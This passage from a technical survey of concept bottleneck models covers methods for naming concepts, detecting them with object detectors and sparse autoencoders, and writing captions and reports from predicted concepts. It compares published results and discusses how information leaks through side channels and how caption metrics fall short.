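Yang and colleagues published some of the concepts that LaBo weighted most heavily. The table groups a few of these by whether a photograph could show them.

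| Class | Could be visible | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic tern | small white bird with a black cap | breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia |
| Water lily | lily pads float | member of the nymphaeaceae family |
| Hammer | long, thin tool with a wooden handle | great tool for pounding object |
| Archery | grip bow tightly in their left hand | keep bow and arrows in safe and dry place when not in use |
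| Dermatofibroma (a skin growth) | thin white halo around them | generally not painful |

A photograph of a tern doesn't show its breeding range, but CLIP still scores how well the photograph matches a phrase about that range, and the label predictor uses the score. CLIP learned from captions, so it may have linked the phrase to seabirds, ice or the tern itself. The score would then indicate the species or its surroundings, although the explanation presents it as a fact about breeding. Some concepts are also false. One of the top concepts for the Barberton daisy is that its scientific name is "taraxacum officinal", a misspelling of the dandelion's scientific name.

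Yang and colleagues asked online workers to judge 100 highly weighted concepts from each of 11 datasets. On average, the workers marked 4.8% as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they didn't know. The rates varied by subject, and Yang and colleagues describe GPT-3's knowledge of flowers as largely non-visual. De Santis and colleagues also found that language models' lists for skin lesions often included concepts that were non-visual, such as "warm to the touch", or missing from the data, such as "medical report".

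### Confirming concepts with an object detector

CLIP gives one score for the whole image and doesn't indicate where the concept is. In 2024, Srivastava, Yan and Weng introduced VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector instead. A language model again lists concepts for each class. GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts arbitrary phrases, then searches the training images for each concept. Its detections become yes-or-no labels, which are used to train the concept predictor much as human labels would be.

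This should remove many concepts that can't be seen, because a detector should find nothing for "breeds in Greenland". But a detector can return false matches, and De Santis and colleagues point out a more serious flaw. To save computation, VLG-CBM searches for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model listed it. Suppose the language model lists "yellow breast" for goldfinches but omits it for yellow warblers. The detector never checks the warblers, so VLG-CBM labels them all as having no yellow breast. The concept is then positive only for goldfinches, which makes it nearly the same as the label "goldfinch", and the concept predictor can learn to recognize the species instead of the breast color. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds stayed close to that of the original network.

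They corrected this by running the detector for every concept on every image. This removes the hint about the class, but they estimate that it would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor for ImageNet. The correction also doesn't improve the language model's list of concepts. The corrected model's strongest concept for a photograph of a melanoma was "cancer", which restates the diagnosis.

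### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

A list written in advance may leave out what the network actually uses. Sparse autoencoders start from the network's own features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a feature vector a, encodes it as a list h of mostly zero values, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E) and â = W_D h + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_E and W_D are learned weight matrices, and b and b_E are learned offsets. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|. The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second keeps most entries of h at zero. Each entry has its own direction, a column of W_D. Training uses no concept names, but researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable property.

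Discover-then-Name (Rao et al., 2024) applies this to CLIP's image features and uses h itself as the concept layer. It names each entry with the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to the entry's direction. Every entry gets a name, even if the closest word is a poor match.

De Santis and colleagues (2026) treat a concept's name as a guess that needs testing. Their method, M-CBM, works with any trained image network.

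1. An autoencoder decomposes the network's features, and the researchers discard entries that are almost never active.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, receives ten images that strongly activate an entry, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It proposes a name, which may not be a class name.
3. GPT-4.1 then receives the name and 25 reference images, and labels up to about 1,000 images per concept as having or lacking it. Half of them activated the entry and half did not, and both halves are spread across classes to avoid VLG-CBM's flaw.
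4. A new concept predictor trains on these labels, and a sparse linear label predictor trains on its outputs.

The third step is the main correction to Discover-then-Name. If the name fits the autoencoder's direction badly, the new concept predictor learns from images that GPT-4.1 labeled as matching the name. This also weakens the link to the original network, because the concept now depends on how GPT-4.1 applied the name and may no longer match the direction the network used.

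GPT-4.1 can make errors both when it names concepts and when it labels images. Some of its concepts for moles referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting had emphasized the skin around the mole. On CUB, its labels agreed with the human annotations 69% of the time when it labelled 25 photographs at once, and 74% when it labelled them one at a time. Those annotations are noisy, so neither figure measures GPT-4.1's true accuracy. Labelling one image at a time would raise the cost for ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250. De Santis and colleagues also tried an openly available model, InternVL3.5, which gave vaguer and more repetitive names. After merging duplicates, they had 195 bird concepts, compared with 278 from GPT-4.1.

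They also compared different bottlenecks' explanations for the same photographs. In the table, "NOT" marks a concept whose low value contributed to the decision, and VLG-CBM is the corrected version.

| Model | Great grey shrike | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | black cap and white "eyeline"; a white breast | NOT dryness or scaling; NOT hair follicles |
| VLG-CBM | NOT red shoulders; NOT stocky body; NOT large black spider | cancer; redness erythema |
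| Discover-then-Name | colors; kramer; field; beige; flea | magnesium; ted |
| M-CBM | black mask across eyes; gray body with white underparts | blue-white veil; NOT scattered light brown pigmentation |

Discover-then-Name misidentified the shrike, and the label-free model misidentified the melanoma. M-CBM's list is the only one a birdwatcher or dermatologist would probably recognise as a set of reasons, and it includes the veil that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had considered too specialised for CLIP. But these are single photographs, and M-CBM's developers chose them. A sensible concept name also doesn't prove that the concept's value tracks it, and De Santis and colleagues say that nobody yet has a systematic way to check this.

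Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, address non-visual concepts more directly. They also decompose CLIP's image features with an autoencoder, but use it only to generate candidate concepts. A vision-language model describes the images that most strongly activate each entry, and a language model summarises the descriptions into short phrases. The language model then scores each phrase, and is instructed to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help separate the classes and don't merely describe the background.

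Their selection rule differs from LaBo's. It adds phrases one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the error in rebuilding the images' CLIP vectors as weighted sums of the phrases' text vectors, and it skips any phrase whose vector is already a combination of those chosen. For a new image, the method finds a few phrases with text vectors c₁, c₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … such that

image vector ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

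The weights are the concept values. In a study with 39 volunteers, the explanations scored higher than LaBo-style ones on three criteria: visibility in the picture, faithfulness to it, and a clear causal link to the predicted class.

Visible concepts can still be wrong. For a Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog without stripes, the top concepts included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" and "a black dog with a short snout". One reason may be that the weights measure how much of each phrase's text vector goes into the sum, given the other phrases on the list, and don't directly measure whether a concept is present. Adding a phrase to the list can therefore change the weight of "yellow breast" on the same photograph. Gong and colleagues also expect weaker results on skin tumours, which general-purpose models struggle to describe in the correct terms.

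### Mixing named and unnamed concepts

When the named concepts are incomplete, a builder can keep them and let the model learn the rest. The hybrid version of the post-hoc bottleneck adds a second linear predictor r, which works directly on the network's features:

output = g(concept values) + r(f(x)).

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the label predictor g first and then freeze it, so r learns only to correct the remaining errors. The concept weights stay the same, but r is a side channel, and they warn that a concept's overall effect on the output may no longer match its weight.

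They tested this on classes whose training photographs were misleading. In one case, every training photograph of a table contained a dog, but the test photographs did not. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points in the plain bottleneck but only 5.8 in the hybrid, presumably because r still carried information about the dog. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and the gains were nearly equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points.

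Later designs try to name the unnamed part, link it to the named concepts, or discard it. According to Gong and colleagues, Res-CBM (2024) approximates the side channel by adding new concepts one at a time, and OpenCBM (2024) searches an open vocabulary for the missing ones. Marcou and colleagues leave the extra variables unnamed but link them to the named concepts. Gong and colleagues go furthest by discarding any part of the image vector that their chosen phrases can't rebuild, so the label predictor never receives it.

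## Writing an image caption from named concepts

A caption is harder for a bottleneck model to produce than a class name, because the model has to choose words, order them and decide what to leave out, rather than pick one of 200 bird species. In most captioning systems, an image network turns the photograph into a vector, a language network turns the vector into a sentence, and the two are trained together end to end. A captioner with a readable step first detects named concepts, such as "dog" and "frisbee", and then writes the sentence from them.

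How much the concepts explain a caption depends on whether the sentence generator also receives image features. If it does, those features are a side channel, so the concepts can influence the caption without determining it.

### Detecting words and putting them in order

Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, used the 1,000 most common words in a set of training captions as their concepts. The captions came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each. A caption containing "frisbee" doesn't mark where the frisbee is, so the detector scans the photograph on a 12 by 12 grid of overlapping regions. It gives each region j a probability pⱼ that the word applies there, and combines them into one value for the image:

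p = 1 − Π(1 − pⱼ).

For example, three regions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give p = 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.64. Training raises p for images whose captions contain the word and lowers it for other images.

Because the labels come from captions, a high value for "dog" means that a person would probably mention a dog. Fang and colleagues point out that such a detector will favour prominent dogs over those in the background, so a low value doesn't show that there is no dog. The detectors were also much better at nouns, which averaged 41% on average precision, than at verbs, which averaged 21%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks images whose captions include the word above other images. "Polar" reached 95%, presumably because of polar bears, and "few" only 2.5%.

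In the second stage, a language model trained on over 400,000 captions predicts each next word from the words so far and the detected words not yet used. If the detectors found "dog", "frisbee", "grass" and "jump", the model has three detected words left to use after writing "a dog". It can also add words that no detector found, including the 100 most frequent words and any word that followed the previous one in training. A search keeps the most probable partial sentences and produces a list of complete candidates, favouring those that use many of the detected words.

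The last stage re-ranks the candidate sentences by their probability, their length, the number of detected words they mention, and their similarity to the photograph. Two more networks compute this similarity, much as CLIP later did. The similarity score lets information from the photograph bypass the detected words, but it can only affect which of the existing candidates is chosen.

### What the scores count

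Researchers usually score a generated caption by comparing it with several human captions of the same photograph, called references.

| Score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | The share of the caption's words that also occur in a reference |
| BLEU-4 | The same for runs of one to four words, combined |
| METEOR | Matching words in both directions, including synonyms and words with the same stem |
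| CIDEr | Matching runs of words, with more weight for runs that are rare in the dataset |
| SPICE | Matching objects, attributes and relations, whatever the wording |

BLEU also penalises captions that are too short. Perplexity measures the language model's uncertainty about each next word of a human-written caption, so it doesn't require a generated one. Lower perplexity is better.

Suppose the reference is "a dog jumps to catch a frisbee on the grass" and the system writes "a frisbee jumps to catch a dog on the grass". Every word matches, as do seven of the nine two-word sequences, but only one of the seven four-word sequences does. SPICE would count the dog, the frisbee and the grass as matches, but not the reversed relation between the dog and the frisbee.

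These scores match human judgement only roughly. On Fang and colleagues' test photographs, their system's captions had a BLEU score of 25.7%, while captions written by people scored 19.3%. Yet when people compared a system caption with a human one, the majority rated the system's as equal or better only 34% of the time. A system can score well by using common phrases that are likely to appear in at least one reference caption, while people describe the same scene in many different ways.

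Comparisons between versions of the same system are more useful. An early version gave the language model only the words that had passed the detection threshold. Adding the detectors' scores, which made the hard concepts soft, raised BLEU from 16.9% to 20.1% and the share of captions rated equal or better from 12.3% to 20.8%. In the final system, adding the image-similarity score raised BLEU from 23.6% to 25.7%. The system therefore achieved most of its BLEU score without this side channel.

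### Writing from 256 probabilities

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *What Value Do Explicit High Level Concepts Have in Vision to Language Problems?*, asked whether a captioner should have a concept layer. They chose 256 common caption words, merging variants such as "ride" and "riding". A network scores each word on up to 51 regions of the photograph, including the whole image. The highest score for each word goes into a list V of 256 probabilities.

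The sentence generator is a recurrent network, which reads and writes one word at a time and carries a hidden state forward. It receives V once, before the first word, and then writes the caption S by predicting each word from V and the words before it:

log p(S | V) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, V).

The generator receives no information about the photograph except the 256 concepts, so this is a true bottleneck, and a reader can check every input to the caption. But the generator can write any of 8,791 words, most of which have no concept of their own. If a caption mentions a leash and "leash" isn't among the concepts, the generator inferred it from the concepts it received.

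Wu and colleagues compared this with generators that received image features directly. The table gives their COCO scores, multiplied by 100.

| What the sentence generator receives | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a standard image network | 61 | 19 | 56 |
| Features from the same network, fine-tuned to predict the concepts | 68 | 25 | 73 |
| Concepts predicted from the fine-tuned features | 69 | 28 | 82 |
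| Concepts predicted from many image regions | 74 | 31 | 94 |
| True concepts | 80 | 40 | 107 |

The readable step accounts for only part of the rise in CIDEr from 56 to 94. Fine-tuning on the concept labels added 17 points even without a bottleneck, and examining separate regions added 12. The second and third rows give the fairest estimate of the bottleneck's own effect, a gain of 9 points, because they use the same image features. The score in the true-concept row is somewhat inflated because Wu and colleagues derived the true concepts from the test photographs' own captions, then scored the output against those same captions.

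When they gave the generator both the concepts and the image features, BLEU-1 was 71, lower than the 74 from concepts alone. Wu and colleagues suggest, in discussing a related task, that the concept layer helps by discarding irrelevant image detail that the generator might otherwise link to chance features of the wording. That would explain why adding the image features lowered the score, although they report only one score for the combination.

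### When the generator also receives the image

*Image Captioning with Semantic Attention* (You, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes a recurrent network that combines image features with a list of words detected in the image. The network receives the image features only at the first step, as an overview of the scene. At each later step, it uses the word it has just written to compute a weight for every detected word, and takes the weighted words as input. A second set of weights, computed from the hidden state, helps choose the next word. Two penalties discourage the network from relying on one detected word throughout the sentence or spreading its weight over many words at once.

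The weights show which detected words the network used at each step, but they don't fully explain the caption because they don't show what v contributed. That contribution could be large even though v enters only once. The feature-based generators that Wu and colleagues tested also received the image only once, and they wrote entire captions from it.

Editing a concept's score shows how the two designs differ. Suppose the detectors give "dog" 0.95, "frisbee" 0.90, "grass" 0.85, "jump" 0.70 and "ball" 0.05, and both systems write "a dog jumping to catch a frisbee on the grass". Someone then lowers "frisbee" to 0.05 and raises "ball" to 0.90. What follows is predicted from how the systems work, not measured in an experiment.

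In Wu and colleagues' design, the generator receives only the edited list, not the photograph, so it should write "a dog jumping to catch a ball on the grass". It could still write "frisbee" if dogs that jump on grass nearly always chase frisbees in the training captions, but that mistake would come from the remaining concepts and the generator's training.

In You and colleagues' design, v still comes from a photograph with a frisbee in it, even though the list now contains "ball". The caption might name the ball or the frisbee, or avoid the conflict with "a dog jumping in the air", and a reader can't tell from the list which to expect. Even if "frisbee" changes to "ball" in the caption, the dog and the grass may still come from v. Debot and Marra's test for side channels could measure how much the caption depends on v by replacing v with its average over many images.

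Fang and colleagues' system falls between the two. Given the edited list, the language model would write candidate sentences with "ball", but the re-ranking stage compares candidates with the original photograph and might rank one without the ball highest, such as "a dog jumping on the grass". Re-ranking could restore the frisbee only if the language model had already included one in a candidate.

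### What a list of words leaves out

The words "dog", "frisbee", "grass" and "jump" suggest one obvious sentence, but adding "man" makes them ambiguous. The man may be throwing the frisbee for the dog to catch, or he may be jumping for it while the dog watches. An unordered list doesn't specify who does what to whom, so the sentence generator defaults to the arrangement that was most common in its training captions.

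Fang and colleagues see writing captions from named concepts as a strength, because a language model can use its knowledge of typical scenes to correct noisy detections. In their example, the model learns that people usually sit on chairs and rarely stand on them. But if the detectors find only "person" and "chair", the model will wrongly describe someone standing on a chair to change a light bulb as sitting on it.

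Which words often occur together in the training captions can also affect which objects a model mentions. Luo (2021), in *Goal-Driven Text Descriptions for Images*, trained a network to rebuild captions from sets of tags. In COCO, "pillow" and "cat" occur together unusually often. A model trained on COCO captions therefore ranked "pillow" as the most informative tag for one photograph and "cat" much lower, and its predicted caption reflected the same bias. Such a network can describe an object that isn't among the named concepts it receives, even though they are its only input.

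A list of single words also leaves out counts, positions and which adjective belongs to which noun. The words "black", "white", "dog" and "cat" could describe a black dog and a white cat or a white dog and a black cat, and "dog" could refer to one dog or three.

Wu and colleagues also tested their concept-based model on answering questions about images. On questions whose answer is a number, it scored 36.1%, a comparable model with image features scored 35.3%, and a model that never received the image scored 34.9%. People scored 83.4%. These results suggest that the concept list, which lacks counts, and the image features of the time were both poor bases for counting.

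### Joining noun phrases

Phrases used as concepts keep some information that single words lose. "Two men" includes a count, and "a black dog" attaches the colour to the right animal. *A Neural Compositional Paradigm for Image Captioning* (Dai, Fidler and Lin, 2018) describes CompCap, a system that uses phrases this way. COCO's captions contain only about 3,000 distinct noun phrases that occur more than 50 times, few enough to train a yes-or-no classifier for each. For a new photograph, the system removes phrases that nearly repeat the meaning of others and keeps the seven with the highest scores.

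It then builds the caption in steps.

1. A connecting module considers every ordered pair of phrases. For each pair it picks the most suitable link from about 1,000 connecting phrases found in the training captions, or marks the pair as impossible to join.
2. Each joined phrase gets a score, which is the sum of its two parts' scores and the score of the link. The highest-scoring phrase replaces its two parts in the pool.
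3. An evaluation module estimates whether the new phrase is a complete caption. If it isn't, the process repeats.

For the frisbee photograph, the system might join "a dog" and "a frisbee" with "jumping to catch", then join the result to "the grass" with "on". Most captions need two or three such steps. At each step, the system scores the two possible orders separately, such as "a dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "a frisbee jumping to catch a dog".

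A reader can follow how the caption is assembled from start to finish, but the noun phrases don't fully determine its wording. They supply the objects and their attributes. The connecting module also uses features of the whole image and its regions to choose the words that link the phrases. If someone replaces "a frisbee" with "a ball", any caption that uses the phrase will contain "a ball" word for word. But whether the caption says the dog is catching the ball, chasing it or lying beside it still depends partly on the photograph.

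Dai and colleagues compared CompCap with captioners that write from left to right, using the same image network for all. TopDown is a captioner that focuses on different image regions as it writes. "Features plus phrases" is a left-to-right captioner that receives both image features and the scores from CompCap's noun-phrase classifiers. The caption evaluation scores are for the COCO dataset.

| System | SPICE | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
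|---|---|---|---|
| Standard left-to-right captioner | 17.4 | 92.6 | 30.2 |
| Features plus phrases | 18.0 | 96.6 | 31.2 |
| TopDown | 18.7 | 101.1 | 32.4 |
| CompCap | 19.9 | 86.2 | 25.1 |
| CompCap with true noun phrases | 36.8 | 122.2 | 42.8 |
| CompCap with true phrases and true joining order | 33.8 | 182.6 | 64.1 |

CompCap had the best SPICE score and the worst CIDEr and BLEU-4 scores. Dai and colleagues argue that this is because CIDEr and BLEU favour word sequences that are common in the training captions, which left-to-right generators tend to reproduce. In their examples, a standard captioner wrongly described three different buildings with some version of "a building with a clock". About 90% of CompCap's captions did not appear in the training set, compared with 45% to 50% for the other models.

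But a novel caption can still be bad. CompCap, for example, produced "a bike and a car is on a parking meter". Giving the system more than seven phrases raised its SPICE score and lowered its CIDEr score, so part of its SPICE advantage may come from mentioning more things in less well-formed sentences.

The results with true phrases show that the system is weakest at recognising what is in the photograph. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the phrases come from the captions used for scoring. In the last row, the system follows the structure of one reference caption and only has to supply the connecting words, which explains much of the jump in CIDEr and BLEU-4.

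Separating the stages also made the second stage, which joins phrases into a caption, easier to train. With only 1% of the usual data for that stage, CompCap's scores stayed steady while other systems' scores fell, though its noun-phrase classifiers still had all their training data. Its scores also dropped little when Dai and colleagues trained the joining modules on COCO and tested them on another dataset, or the reverse. Captions in different datasets describe different objects but join them in much the same way.

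A *scene graph* would make the relations readable as well. It lists the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them, such as (dog, catching, frisbee) and (dog, on, grass). SPICE compares captions by first converting them into scene graphs. A generator that received only a scene graph would have an explicit record of who was doing what, and a person could swap the dog and the man without changing any other concept.

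The hard part is predicting the graph. With 100 kinds of object and 20 relations, there are 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 possible triples, which is too many to build a detector for each. So a system has to predict the objects and relations separately and work out which belong together. Fang and colleagues' low precision for verbs suggests that the relations would be the least reliable part.

### Captions from an ordinary classifier

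All these captioners learned from photographs with human captions. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) produce captions from an image classifier that was never trained on captions. They also avoid using CLIP to score the concepts. They argue that the explanation would then reflect how CLIP matches words to images, which may differ from what the classifier has learned.

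Their method, TextUnlock, keeps the classifier as it is. For an image, the classifier computes a feature vector f and then a probability oᵢ for each of its classes. A separate text encoder, trained only on text, turns each class name into a vector uᵢ, using the phrase "an image of a goldfish" for the class "goldfish". Sammani and colleagues train a small network that maps f to a new vector f̃ of the same length as the text vectors. The similarity sᵢ between f̃ and uᵢ becomes the new score for class i, and training minimises

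L = −Σᵢ oᵢ log(exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

The loss is smallest when the new scores give the same class probabilities as the original classifier. Training therefore needs images and class names, but no labels, captions or concept annotations. Across 40 classifiers, the converted versions lost about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on average.

The mapped vector f̃ can then be compared with the text vector of any word. Sammani and colleagues expect this to work because text encoders place related words close together. "Fins", "orange" and "freshwater" should lie near "goldfish", so an image that maps close to "goldfish" will also score highly for those words.

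But this means that "fins" can score highly even if the model hasn't detected any fins. The classifier may recognise a goldfish by its colour, and the text encoder then adds concepts usually associated with goldfish. When the converted model identified a dumbbell, its top concept was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues attribute this to a known bias, since most training photographs of dumbbells show an arm lifting one. The text encoder might also link "dumbbell" with lifting arms regardless of the photographs, and this example can't separate the two explanations.

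Some associations come from another meaning of the class name. When the concept list is the 20,000 most common English words, the class "drake" (a male duck) gets concepts such as "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associates the name with the musician Drake. Sammani and colleagues say such words contribute only about 0.01% of the class score and that a concept list written for the dataset greatly reduces the problem.

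For classification, they multiply the concept scores by a second set of similarities, between concepts and class names. If the rows of C are the concept vectors and the rows of U are the class vectors, the class scores are

S = (f̃Cᵀ)(CUᵀ).

The second factor needs no training, which is why the model is called unsupervised. The text vectors have only 384 entries, and there are up to 20,000 concepts. The full list of scores therefore almost certainly contains enough information to reconstruct f̃ exactly, and so filters out nothing.

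Their experiment with a much shorter list supports the same conclusion. It used five concepts for each of ten classes, such as "fish" and "fins" for the tench. When they set the scores of the true class's five concepts to zero, accuracy with one classifier fell from 96.8% to 76.0%. The drop shows that the concepts matter, but the model still identified about three-quarters of the photographs using the 45 concepts meant for other classes.

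### Two ways of producing the sentence

The main captioning method adapts ZeroCap, an earlier system that relied on CLIP. It uses the small language model GPT-2 without changing its weights, and places adjustable vectors called a *prefix* before the text.

At each step, GPT-2 proposes several next words. The method adds each one to the sentence so far, converts the result into a vector with the text encoder, and measures how close that vector is to f̃. It then adjusts the prefix so that GPT-2 gives more probability to the words that bring the sentence closer to f̃, and adds the most probable word to the sentence. It writes 20 sentences this way and keeps the one closest to f̃.

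The captions describe the classifier's features in words, which may be useful, but they don't pass through its concept layer. Each sentence has to match f̃, a list of 384 numbers with no individual meanings, so a person who wanted to change "frisbee" to "ball" would have no "frisbee" entry to edit.

A second version does write from concepts. It finds the words and common verbs with the highest scores for the photograph and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt for the language model GPT-4o mini. The prompt also includes six human captions from COCO as examples of style and an instruction to add nothing from the model's own knowledge. A person can read everything GPT-4o mini receives about the photograph, and replacing "frisbee" with "ball" in the prompt removes the frisbee from its input. The model may still add details despite the instruction, and when the list contains "dog", "jump"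 and "grass", the model has to fill in how they relate.

Sammani and colleagues compared both versions with two CLIP-based captioners, ZeroCap and ConZIC. None of these systems was trained on COCO's captions.

| Captioner | SPICE | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConZIC | 5.2 | 12.8 | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| ZeroCap | 5.5 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| Matched to f̃, ResNet-50 classifier | 6.2 | 15.9 | 10.2 | 1.4 |
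| Matched to f̃, ConvNeXtV2 classifier | 6.9 | 17.9 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Written from concepts, ConvNeXtV2 classifier | 7.2 | 18.7 | 12.7 | 4.4 |

The version that writes from concepts scored highest on all four measures, but this can't be credited to the concepts because that version also had a much more capable language model and six examples of the style of COCO captions. Sammani and colleagues attribute the rise in BLEU-4 and METEOR to style, and the gains in CIDEr and SPICE are small.

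Replacing the concept list of 20,000 common words with one made for ImageNet's classes lowered the ResNet-50 classifier's CIDEr score from 17.0 to 12.0. This is better evidence that the concepts shape the captions.

All these scores are low. CompCap, which trained on COCO's captions, had a CIDEr of 86.2. One of the captions matched to f̃ reads "Gordon, who was born in a dog and Labrador puppy". ImageNet's classes don't include people, who appear in many COCO photographs, and the mapping network never trained on actions. A high score for "jump" may therefore reflect little more than which words appear near it in text. The CLIP-based systems did learn from captioned images, but they did no better on CIDEr or SPICE.

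### Medical reports from predicted findings

A radiology report is a long caption for which a list of named findings already exists. A two-stage system would predict the findings from the scan and then write the report from them. With the knee concepts that Koh and colleagues used, it might predict 0.9 for bone spurs, 0.7 for narrowing of the joint space and 0.1 for sclerosis, and write "There are bone spurs and probable narrowing of the joint space, but no sclerosis." A radiologist could check the three values and correct any that were wrong before reading the text.

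Unlike an everyday caption, a report on a medical scan often has to say that a finding is absent. The concept list therefore has to distinguish "absent" from "not assessed", which detectors trained on captions, like those of Fang and colleagues, can't do. It also has to include the location and severity of each finding, for the same reason that a captioner needs phrases rather than single words. If the training reports compare scans over time, a generator may learn to write "unchanged since the previous examination" even when it has received only one scan.

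Scores based on matching words are riskier for medical reports. "Evidence of fluid in the lung" and "no evidence of fluid in the lung" differ by one word and have opposite meanings. If the model writes the first and the reference report contains the second, every word the model wrote still matches. Comparing the findings in the two reports would catch the error.

A model can write a radiology report by filling a fixed template that has a set sentence for each finding at each level of severity. Early captioning systems also used templates, but researchers moved away from them because the sentences lacked variety. Variety matters less in a medical report, and a template lets the radiologist trace every sentence to a single finding. A neural generator can produce more natural text, but if it receives features from the scan as well as the findings, it may still report fluid in the lung after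 the radiologist corrects that finding to "absent".

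## Using free text as the intermediate step

A caption can also serve as the intermediate step. One model describes a photograph in sentences, and a second model names the species from those sentences alone. Nobody has to write a concept list in advance, and the description can include details that a list would have left out, such as a leash or a broken wing. In chain-of-thought, by contrast, a language model writes out its reasoning but can still read the original input when it answers.

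*Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (2018) describes an early version, which replaced COCO photographs with text that included answers to a series of questions. Compared with image features, the text lowered performance by about 5% on labeling everything in a photograph and raised it by 10% on retrieving images. Captioners have since improved enough for people to try the idea on fine-grained tasks such as telling bird species apart.

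### Caption Bottleneck Models

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, build a classifier from two models that never train together.

1. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model whose weights stay fixed, writes five captions for each image. The prompt contains a checklist of attributes suited to the dataset, such as colours, markings and parts, and discourages naming the object. Each caption uses a different *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, so the five tend to mention different things.
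2. A program searches the captions for class names and broader group names and replaces them with a neutral phrase such as "the object".
3. RoBERTa, a smaller language model that the researchers fine-tune on the captions and their class labels, reads each caption separately and gives every class a score.
4. The system averages each class's scores over the captions and outputs the class with the highest average.

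Suppose three captions of a goldfinch give scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 2.3 for "goldfinch" and 1.0, 1.8 and 0.8 for "warbler". The averages are 1.6 and 1.2, so the output is "goldfinch", even though the second caption alone would produce "warbler", perhaps because it left out the cap. For ImageNet, which is much larger, the researchers used three captions per image from a larger version of Qwen3-VL.

The captions are readable, but RoBERTa's use of them is not. To find out which phrases matter, Cagliyan and colleagues take the training images that the system classifies correctly, pick out promising phrases from the classifier's gradients, and delete them one at a time. The importance of a phrase w in a caption c for the correct class y is

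Δ(w) = max(0, z_y(c) − z_y(c without w)),

where z_y is the class's score. If deleting "black cap" lowers the goldfinch score from 2.3 to 1.4, the phrase has an importance of 0.9. The method then groups phrases with similar meanings and adds up their importance, and the top groups become the concepts for that class. Because the formula turns negative values into zero, the list omits phrases that counted against the class. Deletion can also miss a phrase that matters. If a caption mentions the black cap twice, removing one mention may hardly change the score.

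These phrases look sensible. GPT-3.5 judged that 92% of the CUB phrases were associated with their species, compared with 86% of VLG-CBM's concepts. But a concept could pass this test without describing anything visible, as "breeds in Greenland" could for an Arctic tern. In another test, the researchers replaced VLG-CBM's own list with their phrases and limited the model to an average of five concepts with non-zero weight per class. Its accuracy on CUB rose slightly, from 75.79% to 76.25%, which suggests that the phrases are at least as useful as the language model's list.

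### Accuracy compared with other bottlenecks

The table gives the accuracies that Cagliyan and colleagues list for four of their six datasets. PS-CBM, HybridCBM and CBM-Suite are more recent concept bottlenecks. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) introduced the explanation bottleneck model, which also generates a description but passes image features to its classifier as well.

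| Model | Input to the classifier | CUB | Flowers | Food | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Concepts, convolutional network | 58.80 | – | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | Concepts, convolutional network | 58.60 | 94.40 | 77.70 | 67.50 |
| LaBo | Concepts, convolutional network | 66.80 | 96.60 | 82.20 | 72.10 |
| VLG-CBM | Concepts, convolutional network | 68.00 | 97.10 | 81.60 | 65.70 |
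| PS-CBM | Concepts, convolutional network | 70.10 | 97.90 | 83.00 | 74.00 |
| HybridCBM | Concepts, vision transformer | 84.25 | 99.23 | 92.62 | 83.67 |
| CBM-Suite | Concepts, vision transformer | 86.73 | – | – | 81.56 |
| Explanation bottleneck | Text and image features | 80.99 | – | – | 67.83 |
| Caption bottleneck | Text only | 76.92 | 84.23 | 93.68 | 73.90 |

Cagliyan and colleagues warn that the methods use different visual backbones (the networks that first process the image), so the table can't be used to rank the bottlenecks themselves. VLG-CBM's score on CUB also varies with the setup, from 68.00% here to 75.79% in the experiment with five concepts per class. The vision transformers in the table are a newer type of network than the convolutional ones, and Qwen3-VL is newer still.

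The caption bottleneck does best on food, where it has the highest score in the table, and worst on flowers, where it is about ten points behind the next lowest. Petal shapes may be harder to describe than the contents of a plate. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by using text would require training an ordinary classifier on Qwen3-VL's own image features and comparing it with the one that reads the captions.

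### Is it free of leakage?

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design "leakage-free" by construction, but use the weaker term "leakage-resistant" when discussing their results. They have good reasons to expect less leakage than in an ordinary soft bottleneck. The captioner is frozen, so the classifier's errors can't change its captions, as they could in joint training. The classifier receives only words, not pixels or image features. Removing the class names also blocks the most obvious shortcut.

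The wording of a caption can still signal the class. Eight yes-or-no choices are enough to distinguish 200 species, and a caption of several sentences contains far more choices than that. If Qwen3-VL tends to write "lemon-yellow" for warblers and "bright yellow" for goldfinches, RoBERTa can learn to use that difference to predict the class, even if a birdwatcher would consider the two phrases interchangeable. It can also learn from which features a caption mentions first or leaves out.

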